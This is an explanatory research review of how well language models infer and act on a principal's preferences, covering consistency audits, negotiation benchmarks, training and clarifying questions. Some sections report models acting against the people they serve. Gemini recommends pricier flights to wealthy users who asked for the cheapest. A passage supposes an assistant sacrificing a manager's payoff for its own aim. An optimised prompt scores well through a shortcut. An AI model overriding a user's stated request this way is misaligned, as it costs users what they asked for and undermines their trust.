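- An *item query* describes one item without a price and asks for the most the person would pay for it.
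- An *offer-pair query* describes two items with their prices and asks how much the second price would have to change to make the two offers equally good. A positive answer means that the person prefers the second offer, because it could cost more and still match the first.

One assumption connects the two types:

U(x, p) = U(x) − p

Here x is an item, p is its price and U(x) is what the item is worth to the person in dollars. Economists call this utility function *quasi-linear*. It treats every dollar as equally valuable, however much the person spends. The audit assumes nothing about how an item's features determine its value, so a model can't fail just because the person's preferences don't fit the additive formula from the lease example.

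Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $300 for flight X and $340 for flight Y. If X costs $250 and Y costs $280, the traveller gains $50 from X and $60 from Y, so Y is the better offer by $10. But when the tester asks how much Y's price would have to rise to make the two offers equally good, the model answers $35, which is $25 more than its first two answers imply.

Y is ahead on both estimates, so the contradiction doesn't affect the recommendation yet. If Y's price rises to $300, its advantage should fall by $20 on either estimate. X is then ahead by $10 on the item queries, while Y is ahead by $15 on the offer-pair query. The two types of question lead to different recommendations whenever Y costs between $290 and $315.

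That comparison is the audit's *query-type check*. The *path check* uses only offer-pair queries. Suppose the model also answers that flight Z is $20 better than X, and that Y is $25 better than Z. Y should then be $45 better than X, so the direct answer of $35 is $10 too low.

Both are local checks, which compare a few answers at a time. A global test uses all of them. It looks for the item values that come closest to reproducing every answer, and measures what is left over as a root mean squared error:

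RMSE = √[(1/Q) Σ (average answer − answer implied by U)²]

Q is the number of questions. For the two item queries and the direct comparison of X and Y, the best-fitting values are about $291.67 and $348.33, which put Y ahead by $26.67. Each of the three answers is then off by $8.33, so the RMSE is also $8.33. That is a third of the $25 contradiction, because the fit spreads the disagreement over three answers. The RMSE can therefore understate the disagreement between the two types of question.

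### Results for six models

In July 2026 Ford and colleagues ran the audit on descriptions of 19 flights, 21 apartments and 3 hotel rooms, with three statements of priorities for each domain. Each model answered 300 questions 15 times. The researchers averaged the repeated answers, then tested whether the remaining disagreement was larger than random variation would produce.

Five of the six models failed this global test for all nine statements, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed it for four. The table shows the average RMSE in dollars and as a percentage of the average price. Apartment figures are monthly and hotel figures are per night.

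| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 (4.6%) | $38 (1.6%) | $109 (19.9%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 (2.1%) | $48 (2.0%) | $104 (18.9%) |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 (4.0%) | $52 (2.2%) | $106 (19.2%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 (3.0%) | $74 (3.2%) | $128 (23.2%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 (4.9%) | $142 (6.1%) | $198 (36.0%) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 (5.0%) | $65 (2.8%) | $247 (44.9%) |

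The invented flights have an RMSE of about 3% of their average price, so they are about as inconsistent as the real answers about flights.

Counting failed tests is a poor way to choose a model. Qwen failed the fewest tests but had the largest errors for hotels. Its answers must have varied more from one call to the next, which makes a real contradiction harder to distinguish from chance. For apartments, Qwen passed all three tests and Gemini failed all three, even though Qwen's average RMSE was higher.

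The design partly explains the hotel errors. The fit had 19 free values for 38 answers about flights but only 3 for 23 answers about hotels, so it could match the hotel answers less closely. If the underlying errors were unrelated and equally large, this would raise the hotel RMSE by only about a third. As a percentage of price, the hotel RMSE was four to nine times the flight RMSE. The hotel offers were also strange. They included a half-star room for $1,000 a night, because they combined ratings of 0.5, 2.8 and 5 stars with prices of $100, $550 and $1,000.

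The local checks show where the contradictions were. Each model had 96 path checks and 48 query-type checks. A reversal means the two types of question clearly favoured different offers, after allowing for random variation.

| Model | Failed path checks | Failed query-type checks | Reversals between query types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69% | 85% | 6 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53% | 77% | 4 of 48 |
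| GPT-5.5 | 39% | 83% | 1 of 48 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 40% | 65% | 2 of 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55% | 88% | 5 of 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6% | 42% | 1 of 48 |

Every model failed the query-type check more often than the path check. Across all six models, the preferred offer reversed in 19 of 288 query-type checks (about 7%), compared with 7 of 576 path checks. Twelve of the 19 reversals were for flights and only one was for hotels, although hotels had by far the largest errors in dollars. The hotel prices were hundreds of dollars apart, so one offer was probably well ahead on either estimate. The flight offers were closer together, so a $20 error could change which one was preferred.

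The models did worse on the path check when paths had more steps. In a small extra experiment, the researchers split a change in travel time or floor area into progressively smaller steps. GPT-5.5's total differed from its direct answer by an average of 5.8% of the price with 2 steps and 11.6% with 16. For GPT-OSS, the difference grew from 8.3% to 36.2%. There were only four such paths, but the pattern makes sense if a model makes small errors in the same direction at each step, for example by rounding up.

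Models that grade text have a similar problem. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports that a response with a lower score can beat a higher-scoring one when the same kind of model compares them directly.

### What could explain the contradictions

The model's answers should add up even when the memo is very ambiguous. Suppose an ideal reader can't tell whether the traveller values Y at $40 or $90 more than X. If it answers every question with the average over the possible travellers, its answers will still add up and pass the audit, because the average of a difference is the difference between the averages.

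The quasi-linear formula's assumption that every dollar matters equally is a better explanation for failed checks. Suppose instead that each extra dollar matters more than the last, so that the utility lost by paying a price rises with the square of that price. A traveller with these preferences would pay at most $300 for X and $340 for Y. Offered X at $250 and Y at $280, they would accept an increase of about $17 in Y's price, whereas the quasi-linear formula implies $10. They would fail the query-type check by $7 even though their answers fit one utility function. This fairly extreme assumption explains little of the $25 gap in the example, but it could matter more for hotels, where prices differed by as much as $900. The audit therefore rules out only a utility function that subtracts the price dollar for dollar, and a more flexible one might fit some of the answers better.

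Models may also use different information to answer the two types of question. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less* reports 22 studies of people and argues that people asked for a price think of what similar goods cost, whereas people asked to choose compare the options in front of them. In one study, people considered two macarons now or three in a week. 43% chose the three, but 76% would pay more for the three than for the two. If models do something similar, an item query would produce something like a market price for flight Y, and the answer to an offer-pair query would depend more on the traveller's priorities. Ford and colleagues did not test this, and their results don't show which type of answer describes the person better.

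### Consistent answers can still be wrong

A model can misread a memo and still give answers that fit one utility function. In the lease example, a reader who guesses weights of 70, 20 and 10 can answer every question from those weights and pass any consistency check, but will still choose the firm's worst lease. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), price alone predicted every choice Gemini 3.1 Pro made when it was asked to choose hotel rooms as a student. A utility function that counts only price fits those choices exactly, but it would poorly describe any student who cares about the room.

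Passing one kind of check is also weak evidence that a model would pass the others. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to seven models' own preferences, for example between countries or policies. The rankings predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. But those choices were of the same type as the fitted ones and between the same kinds of outcome, and a ranking can predict such choices even if a model's dollar amounts don't add up.

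Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, set a harder test of models' own preferences by changing the outcomes. They wrote seven versions of each statement, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A coherent model should choose a statement at least as often when it becomes more attractive. GPT-5.4 did so across all seven versions in 41% of comparisons without reasoning and 59% with it. Even one small drop in how often it chose the statement counted as a failure. A tester could run a similar check with a memo. If the model recommends lease B at $10,000 a month, it should also recommend B at $9,500 when nothing else changes.

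### Inconsistent systems can still choose well

Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person, also fails consistency checks. Rotating a board with no pawns and no castling doesn't change who should win, but Fluri and colleagues found that it changed Leela's evaluation, on a scale from −1 to 1, by more than 0.05 in about 20% of positions and by more than 0.25 in 0.6%. Most of these errors were too small to matter much, but a few were severe.

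The size of the mistake matters for preferences too. In the flight example with Y at $300, the wrong choice costs the traveller at most $15 if either estimate is right. When a contradiction changes which option ranks best, the options will often be nearly equal in value, so regret is low whichever one the person gets.

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) provide some evidence about which contradictions matter most, using models that rank school texts and student essays. They asked each model to compare every pair twice, with the order swapped. Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict both times for only 22% of pairs of school texts, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet their final rankings agreed with teachers' about equally well. Across 12 combinations of model and text collection, the accuracy of the ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on pairs that people had rated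 far apart, but only 0.25 with consistency on close pairs. An audit of preferences should therefore give the most weight to contradictions about options that are far apart in value.

Inconsistency can still be a useful warning when nobody knows the right answers. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found that more consistent forecasters were generally more accurate, although scores on some checks had little relationship with accuracy. Nobody has yet shown this link for judgements about a principal's preferences.

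### People contradict themselves too

Slovic's casino gamblers often chose one bet but set a higher price on the other, and people often do the same with everyday products. O'Donnell (2019), in *Essays on the Expression and Measurement of Consumer Preferences*, asked some people to choose between trash bags and ice cream, and asked others how much they would pay for each. 28% chose the trash bags, but 86% would pay more for them than for the ice cream. O'Donnell argues that people choose what appeals to them, but think harder about what is worth buying when they have to name a price. The gap was smaller with real products and money, when 56% chose hand sanitizer over chocolate and 71% bid more for it.

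Auction experiments come closer to the query-type check because they compare a direct price for an exchange with the difference between two values. In Akaichi, Nayga and Gil's *A Note on Initial Endowment Effects in Multi-Unit Vickrey Auctions*, some shoppers in Barcelona received ordinary milk and bid to swap it for organic. Others bid for organic milk outright, and the researchers subtracted the €0.90 price of ordinary milk. The premiums from the two methods differed by €0.05 to €0.21, or 13% to 53% of the usual premium in shops. In Corrigan and Rousu's *The Effect of Initial Endowments in Experimental Auctions* (2006), people bid up to 75% more for a second unit of a product if they had received the first one free.

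Some apparent contradictions may be noise. Suppose someone slightly prefers a safe bet and chooses it 90% of the time, but states prices so erratically that the safe bet gets the higher price only 60% of the time. The percentages differ even though the preference is stable. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, reanalysed 323 earlier experiments and found that stable preferences with noise could account for about 80% of them. Using richer data on the same people's choices and prices, and stronger assumptions, they rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of 84 groups of decisions. They note that such rejections may reflect wrong assumptions rather than unstable preferences.

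Noise is a weaker explanation for the models' inconsistency. Ford and colleagues compared average dollar amounts, so errors in both directions would tend to cancel out, and their tests allowed for the remaining variation. But they collected no answers from people, so their results can't show whether models are more inconsistent than the people they represent. To find out, researchers would have to ask people and models the same questions about the same flights, apartments and hotels.

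### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

Some systems, such as the one in *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025), build a utility function from a model's judgements and can choose well with it. But the audit shows that the function may depend on which questions the designer asks. In the flight example, Y leads by $10 using only the item queries, by $35 using only the offer-pair query, by $26.67 when all three answers are fitted, and by $30 when the offer-pair answer is counted twice. These figures differ because of the choice and weighting of questions, not because of anything about the traveller.

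A designer needs to ask both types of question and see whether the recommended option changes. If it does, the designer should check with the person before presenting the fitted function's choice as what they want. If it doesn't, the contradiction is harmless for that decision. Asking each question more often won't resolve the contradiction, because repetition removes random variation but leaves the average answers in conflict. Testing the fitted function on held-out answers won't reveal the problem if all the answers come from the same type of question.

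Designers should also be wary of building a large comparison from many small ones, because errors can accumulate. Ford and colleagues recommend repeating the audit on the kind of decision the system will handle and choosing a more consistent model where possible. Without some real human judgements, however, designers may choose a model that is consistently wrong.

A payoff table would help show why a model's answers conflict. The firm's table shows that Lease C is $200 a month better than A and B is $1,400 better than C, so B is $1,600 better than A. If the model contradicts itself even when it is given the table, it has trouble producing consistent dollar amounts. If it does so only when it is given the memo, the problem is more likely to be how it interprets prose. Ford and colleagues used only prose descriptions, so their audit can't separate these explanations.

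## Deciding whether a low score shows a missing ability

Suppose a model reads the firm's memo and picks lease A, with a regret of 20 points. It may have been unable to work out the weights, or it may have worked them out and then added up the scores wrongly or pursued some other goal. A tester can narrow down the cause by repeating the decision with one change at a time.

| Check | If the model does well | If the model does badly |
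|---|---|---|
| Ask it for the principal's priorities | It has the information, so the fault is probably in the decision | It misread the memo, unless careful people give the same answer |
| Give it the true utility function | The earlier loss came from the memo or from reading it | It decides badly even with nothing to interpret |
| Give it clearer instructions and more room to reason | The first score understated what it can do | Those instructions and the amount of reasoning weren't the main problem |
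| Show it worked examples or train it | Models of this kind can learn the task, unless a shortcut explains the gain | A limit is more likely, though other training might still work |

The second check needs to come before training. If the tester skips it and training improves the model's choices, the tester won't know whether the model learned to read memos or to do arithmetic.

A model can pass the first check by repeating the memo's order of "rent, then moving in soon, then a break clause". This doesn't show much understanding, because a reader who has the same order but uses weights of 70, 20 and 10 still picks the worst lease. It is better to ask about a trade-off, such as how much extra rent the firm would pay to move in a month sooner. The memo doesn't give the amount, so the tester should accept any answer that a careful person could defend.

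### Understanding payoffs and acting on them

Models sometimes understand a set of payoffs perfectly and act against them. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game in which a model can earn a reward by answering a question of its own, or pay to look up a hidden hazard in another agent's task. In one experiment the other players followed a script, so that looking up the hazard always made the team succeed and answering the question always made it fail. The difference in the model's own payoff was

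U(look up) − U(answer) = α − 0.35 − k

When the model's share of the team's reward (α) is 0.4 and the penalty for looking up the hazard (k) is 0.1, the model earns 0.45 if it looks up the hazard and 0.50 if it answers without doing so. Malenfant tested whether each model knew which action earned more, and separately let it choose between them.

| Model | Understood the payoffs | Looked up the hazard when that paid less |
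|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 99.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 46.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 100% | 70.2% |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 97.9% |

Fable 5 could probably compare two numbers, despite its low score in the last column. In its explanations, it usually acknowledged that answering had the higher payoff, and in one it refused to "trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain". A model's stated reason may not be its real one, but this one fits Fable 5's choices.

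The payoff in this game belonged to the model, and many people would approve of the model giving it up to protect someone else. If an assistant gave up a manager's payoff for the same reason, the manager would incur regret because the assistant had a different aim, even though it understood the manager's.

A tester who gave Claude Opus 4.8 only close decisions would have concluded that it mostly followed its payoffs. Opus looked up the hazard 15% of the time when doing so lowered its payoff by only 0.05, but 59% of the time when the loss was larger.

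Negotiators can also know what the other side wants and gain little from it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, pairs of Qwen3-235B copies negotiated ten terms of a car sale, and some negotiators received a ranked list of the other side's preferences. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers' beliefs about the seller were more than 70% accurate. The table shows the results on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is a side's ideal deal.

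| Who had the list | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The seller's loss could be due to chance, but the list didn't give sellers an advantage. They tended to offer what they thought the buyer wanted without getting much in return. The final price also depended more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price.

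This evidence about inference is weaker than it may seem, because the informed negotiators had the list in their prompts and their accurate beliefs partly repeated it. Being too accommodating also hurts a negotiator's results, but it may do no harm when a model chooses from a fixed set of leases.

### Losing value with the utility function in hand

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* comes close to the second check. In one task, an assistant schedules a meeting for its user with someone who has the opposite preferences. The assistant is given a function that rates every time slot from 0 to 1, so it doesn't have to infer the user's preferences. It scores 1 if it books the user's favourite of the slots free in both calendars, and 0 if it books the least favourite. In the other task, an assistant buys a product for its user as cheaply as it can. Its score is the fraction it keeps for the user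 of the gap between the buyer's and seller's price limits.

Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models nearly always booked a meeting or agreed on a price, but they often gave away much of the value. All four models' scores clustered near zero in the shopping task.

Misreading the user's preferences can't explain these losses. But a score of 1 isn't a fair standard, because a buyer who doesn't know the seller's limit can't be sure of reaching it. The benchmark also counts it as a loss when an assistant compromises over a meeting, though the assistant may be trying to be fair to both people.

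Microsoft also compared each assistant's steps with those of a simple program that gathers information, opens with a good offer for the user and concedes slowly. In 95% of shopping tasks, GPT-4.1 got a poor result without following most of these steps. The other three assistants followed them more often but still did badly in about 90% of tasks. GPT-4.1 hardly bargained, so its score is weak evidence of what it could achieve. The other assistants' scores are better evidence of a limit on ability, at least against that seller.

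### Revealing what the model doesn't know

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, went further and split each model's losses into parts. In their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, a model bargains over a price with a program that has a hidden price limit, level of urgency and bargaining stance. A language model puts the program's offers into words but can't change them. The researchers know exactly how the program behaves, so they can calculate a near-optimal strategy and the correct probabilities for everything the model can't see. They tested models in three conditions:

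- *Base*: the model has only the program's offers and messages.
- *Posterior*: the model also receives the correct probabilities in every round.
- *Revealed*: the model receives the program's actual price limit, urgency and stance.

If U is the average utility in each condition, the total loss is

U(near-optimal) − U(base) = inference + uncertainty + control

- Inference = U(posterior) − U(base)
- Uncertainty = U(revealed) − U(posterior)
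- Control = U(near-optimal) − U(revealed)

The inference part is the loss removed by giving the model the correct probabilities, and the uncertainty part is the loss removed by giving it the facts. The control part is the loss that remains when the model has the facts. The table shows each part as an approximate share of the model's total loss.

| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
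| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |

A negative inference share means the model did worse with the correct probabilities than without them. Opus 4.7 has a negative control share because, once it had the facts, it beat the researchers' approximation of the optimal strategy.

GPT-4o-mini did badly even when it knew everything about the other side, so its main problem was using the information. In the base condition it captured 19% of the available value, while a program that gave up 1% of its remaining room with every offer captured 27%. The stronger models did well once they had the facts. Some of the value they lost to uncertainty was unavoidable, since an ideal negotiator would also do better with facts than with probabilities, but the three conditions don't measure how much.

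A small inference share doesn't prove that a model infers well. The probabilities may have contained no information that Opus 4.7 lacked, or Opus 4.7 may have been unable to use them. The second explanation is more plausible, because no frontier model's beliefs about the program became more accurate over ten rounds.

Better beliefs didn't reliably lead to better deals either. GPT-4o-mini's beliefs were slightly more accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, with average errors of 0.25 and 0.27, but Gemini captured 64% of the available value. All 13 models also did slightly worse when the program's messages reflected its true stance than when they revealed little about it. Zhang and colleagues think friendly messages led models to concede too much. A memo's tone could distract a model in the same way.

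TERMS-Bench tests what a model infers about the other party and gives the model its own side's price limit as a number. But the three conditions could also be used to test what a model infers from a principal's memo. Suppose a model picks lease A after reading the firm's memo. The tester could then tell it that the weights are 50, 30 and 20 with 80% probability, and 80, 15 and 5 with 20% probability. Lease B has the higher average utility under these probabilities, so a model that switches to B had probably misjudged which weights were likely. If it switches only when given the true weights, it has trouble allowing for several possibilities. If it still picks A with the true weights, the problem is in how it chooses between the leases.

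### Clearer instructions, more reasoning and training

When Microsoft told its assistants to consult every available source and push for the best possible outcome, GPT-5.4's average score rose by 0.21 in the calendar task and 0.12 in the shopping task, so its first scores had understated its ability. GPT-4.1 barely improved with the same instructions.

More detailed instructions can also worsen results. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* told negotiators to name something to give up and something to ask for before each offer. When both sides knew each other's preferences, this instruction raised the share of negotiations that ended without a deal from 13% to 20% and did not make the deals more efficient. If scores don't improve with more detailed instructions, the instructions may therefore be poor.

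A low score may reflect too little room to reason rather than a missing ability. In the main version of Malenfant's game, OpenThinker3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B gave answers in the required format only 4% and 14% of the time, so their low scores were weak evidence about their decisions. A limit of 32,768 tokens sharply raised both rates, but neither model's team ever succeeded. GPT-5.4, a larger model, passed more of Ajayi and colleagues' coherence tests when it could reason. Zhang and colleagues used the highest reasoning setting wherever a model offered one, so too little reasoning probably doesn't explain the losses in TERMS-Bench.

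Training can make a much bigger difference. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) adapted Microsoft's two tasks and trained a small model (4 billion parameters) on each, rewarding it only for the final result. They then tested it on new scenarios.

| Model | Shopping | Calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 0.174 | 0.301 |
| Small model after training | 0.838 | 0.540 |
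| GPT-4.1 | 0.804 | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.985 | 0.702 |

Some of the improvement came from a simple change in the model's opening offers as the buyer, which were below its target price 78% of the time after training, compared with 3% before. A small model could evidently learn to bargain well in these tasks, so its scores before training didn't show a limit on what a model of its size could do. Training on one game with several issues to settle improved results in nearly all the other games, but training on games with an unusual structure didn't help elsewhere. A high score after training on one task therefore doesn't by itself show a general ability to serve a user's interests.

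Hua and colleagues also trained models to infer what the other side wanted and to predict its next move. Only accuracy in predicting the next move was associated with better results. This is further evidence that a model can correctly infer someone's preferences without making better decisions.

Examples can teach a model one step of a task without the rest. Malenfant trained small models on scripted demonstrations of his game, in which an agent looked up the hazard and warned its partner, and the partner avoided it. SmolLM3-3B's success rate rose from 1% to 65%. Qwen3-0.6B went from almost never looking up the hazard to doing so 75% of the time, but its team still succeeded in fewer than 1% of games.

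A higher score can also come from a shortcut. Malenfant used a program that rewrites a model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. The new instructions raised Muse Spark 1.1's success rate from 22% to 100%, but Muse went from looking up the hazard on 51% of turns to almost none. In the training games, the option with the highest visible value was always the dangerous one, so the new instructions were to pick the second highest. When Malenfant removed this pattern, Muse succeeded 12.5% of the time with the new instructions and 89% with the original ones.

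A model trained on memos could also improve its score without learning anything about the firm. If the cheapest lease is usually the wrong answer in the training examples, the model could learn to avoid cheap leases. Testers should therefore check whether any gains from training hold up on new decisions where likely shortcuts no longer work.

### Misreading "cheapest" or overriding it

In the Cisco and Carnegie Mellon study, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended much more expensive flights to wealthy people who had asked for the cheapest. It could have misunderstood the request, or understood it and followed another goal. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, suggest that models may take "cheapest" to mean the cheapest flight that suits what a person can comfortably afford. They also write that an agent that recommends something more expensive has ignored the user's instructions,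 but "ignored" is too strong if the model misunderstood the request.

The user gave a neutral reason for booking, such as "I need to make a decision soon", and added "Find the cheapest". Each agent then had to recommend five flights, and the researchers averaged their prices. A list of five might reasonably include some alternatives, which could explain why Gemini's recommendations averaged more than the lowest fare even for poorer users. It doesn't explain the $208 gap between wealthy and poorer users, since both groups made the same request and had the same flights available.

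Gemini's lower prices for poorer users show that it could find cheap flights. When the researchers blocked its access to the financial information in the profile, its average gap across all types of request fell from $177 to $17. Both explanations are consistent with this drop, because a person's wealth could change how a model interprets "cheapest" or what it tries to achieve.

The $200 price cap is only slightly more informative. It nearly closed the gap for most of the more capable models, though not for Gemini. But the lowest fare is $91, so a model that obeys the cap can't have a gap of more than $109, however it interprets "cheapest". Gemini's remaining gap is better evidence that it overrode the request, though carelessness about the limit could also explain it.

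The models' explanations don't show whether the models misread the request or overrode it, because they rarely mention any trade-off between price and other features. The researchers also didn't ask the models what the user wanted or test an instruction to ignore wealth, but a tester could do both. If a model identifies the lowest fare on the list as what the user wants and still recommends a $336 flight, it has overridden the request. If adding "even though I could afford more" to the request leads the model to recommend the lowest fare, it more likely misread the original.

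The traveller loses out equally whether the model misreads the request or overrides it. Niloofar Mireshghallah, one of the study's authors, said in an article by Science X that "knowing I can afford more should not change that goal". But the remedy depends on the cause. Travellers can correct a misreading by being more specific, whereas developers may have to change the training of a model that gives its own estimate of a person's needs more weight than the request.

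A good score may also reflect a missing ability. Two small models, Qwen3.5-2B and GPT-5-nano, had average gaps of only $14 and $13. Qwen looked at the financial information in 30% of trials, which Priyanshu and colleagues attribute to limited ability. GPT-5-nano usually found the information but didn't act on it, so only its result suggests that a model can detect a user's wealth and still follow the request.

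### A limit on ability or a product of the test

Low scores may reflect a real limit, since failures persist even when models get help. Microsoft's assistants still gave away value when they had the user's preferences and explicit advice. In TERMS-Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 barely improved when given the correct probabilities, and every model tested did worse when the other side's messages were more informative. These models come from several companies, so one developer's training choices can't explain the pattern. Perhaps the models can describe preferences well but can't reliably use them over a series of decisions.

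The argument against a missing ability is that scores depend too much on the test. GPT-4.1 scored near zero in Microsoft's shopping task and 0.804 in Hua and colleagues' version. The new version may have had an easier seller, but that would mean the original score also partly reflected the seller. Hua and colleagues attribute the low scores to training that rewards general-purpose assistants for openness and agreement, habits that help in most conversations but hurt in a negotiation. Some of the evidence for a missing ability also comes from older models, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.985 in Hua and colleagues' version.

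Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. A manager who gives a memo to an AI assistant cares how it performs with ordinary instructions, so a skill that appears only after special training doesn't help. Someone asking what language models can do in principle should give more weight to the trained model's success.

One clear success on new cases, with shortcuts ruled out, shows that a model can do the task. A failure shows only that the instructions and training the tester tried were not enough, so the claim that models have reached a limit becomes more convincing as more methods fail.

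Most of these experiments also test bargaining, which a model doesn't need when it chooses from a list. A model's ability to infer utility functions from prose is probably limited if it picks the right leases when given the payoff table but does much worse than careful people when given the memo instead, even after clear instructions and training. None of these experiments ran all four checks (the payoff table, the comparison with people, clear instructions and training) on a principal's memo.

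## Recovering the missing information with questions, choices and written-out utilities

When a memo leaves the decision open, the easiest step is to check whether the missing information matters, which takes none of the principal's time. The model can score the leases with several sets of weights that fit the memo, and act if the same lease always wins. If B's landlord cut the rent to $8,000, for example, B would match A on rent and beat it on everything else, so the weights would no longer matter. At $10,000, B is best under only 59% of the weights that fit the firm's ranking, so the model needs more information.

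### Choosing a question by its effect on the decision

A question is worth asking only if some answer to it would change the decision. Decision theorists measure this with the *value of information*:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) max E[U(x) | y] − max E[U(x)]

Here q is a question and y is a possible answer. The first term is the average utility of the best option once the answer is known, and the second is the utility of the best option now. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a procedure for language models based on this formula. The model drafts a few questions with fixed answers, estimates how likely each answer is, and works out what it would choose after each one. It then subtracts a penalty for the user's time from each question's value and asks the question with the highest result. If no question's value exceeds its penalty, the model acts instead of asking.

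The table applies the formula to the lease decision, assuming that all weights that fit the ranking are equally likely and that the firm answers accurately.

| Question | Value in points |
|---|---|
| Which factor matters most? | 0 |
| How much more rent would you pay for a break clause? | 4.9 |
| How much more rent would you pay to move in a month sooner? | 6.2 |
| All three weights, if the firm could state them | 6.6 |

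The first question adds nothing because the memo already contains the answer, which leaves open whether A or B is the better lease. The question about moving in sooner recovers nearly everything the memo left out. If the firm would pay less than about $180 a month to move in sooner, A is better whatever the break clause is worth, and if it would pay $400 or more, B is better. Between those amounts, the better lease also depends on the value of the break clause, and a model that can ask only one question should switch from A to B at about $267.

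The firm in the example would answer $400, so the model would choose B, as the ideal reader did without asking. The question is useful because other firms could have written the same memo but answered $100, and they would be better off with A.

Many systems instead ask whatever they expect to reduce their uncertainty the most. If the firm answers $500, B is best whatever the break clause is worth, so a question about the clause would narrow down the weights but waste the manager's time. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states the general rule that a question has no positive information value if its answer changes neither the agent's beliefs, nor what it is authorized to do, nor the value of its actions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports better results with fewer questions when an assistant considers the value of a question rather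 than the expected reduction in uncertainty. Its method also places less value on asking first when the user can easily correct a mistake afterwards. For example, a question is worth less before shortlisting a lease, which the manager can cross off in seconds, than before signing one, which is hard to undo.

Dong and colleagues tested their procedure on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative kept asking questions until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold, regardless of how much a correct answer was worth. Correctly guessing an animal earned 1 point and correctly diagnosing a patient earned 10, so a model that is 80% sure has far more reason to ask another question about the patient than about the animal.

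The procedure depends on the model's own probabilities, so a model that is wrongly certain that every firm wants the lowest rent will not ask whether a particular firm does. The procedure also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss facts that matter only in combination. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared-ride planning task in which a 25-minute limit on each ride made no difference by itself but changed the best plan once the planner knew the other facts.

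### Whether models ask the right questions

Research on having language models interview people about their preferences goes back to *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave 388 people five minutes each to convey their views on one of three subjects: which articles they would read, which email addresses a website should accept, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Some people wrote a prompt, while others answered GPT-4's questions or judged examples it made up. GPT-4 then predicted their verdicts on new cases. Its predictions were better on all three subjects when people had answered yes-or-no questions than when they had written their own prompts, although the study was too small to establish the difference for stealing bread. People found answering questions no more demanding than writing a prompt.

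Questions and examples can reveal exceptions that a writer forgot. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". GPT-4, which asked the questions, was told to make them informative but did not calculate whether an answer would change anything.

In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to ask better questions. They took written profiles of film viewers and removed one piece of information at a time, writing a question that would recover each piece. The model learned to ask these questions in reverse order, starting from an empty profile. With up to ten questions, its score for how closely the recovered profile matched the wording of the original rose from 0.40 to 0.68 out of 1.

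This is weak evidence about decisions, because a language model played the viewer and nobody checked whether the recovered profiles led to better film recommendations. The score also counts facts that would never affect a choice. The trained model moves from broad questions, such as favourite genre, to narrow ones, such as favourite director. That is a natural way to build a profile, but in the lease example the model would probably start by asking which factor matters most.

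Tang and colleagues tested directly whether models look for the facts that matter. In their 43 planning tasks, a person or a simulated user knows facts that the model's records lack. Some change the best plan, while others sound just as important but don't. For example, two vehicles may both have to return early, but only one of the deadlines affects the routes. Four frontier models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that only sounded important. When the models had every fact from the start, 5% to 28% of their first plans were unworkable, compared with 58% to 98% when they had to ask for the missing facts. They could usually solve the problem once they had the information, but were poor at working out what to ask.

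Most of these hidden facts were about things like deadlines and capacities, and only 9% changed the plan's goal. The rules also stopped users from answering general questions such as "any other constraints?", which a real manager could answer. Models might therefore do better with a cooperative principal and a short list of attributes.

However, people don't always give the model the information it needs. A manager who sees lease A may reply only that it "doesn't work for us", and the model then has to ask whether the problem is the six-month wait. In the study, when the model proposed a wrong plan, 43% of replies from the 19 human participants omitted the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. Tests with simulated users, like the one on film profiles, may therefore overstate how well asking questions works.

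### Learning from a few choices

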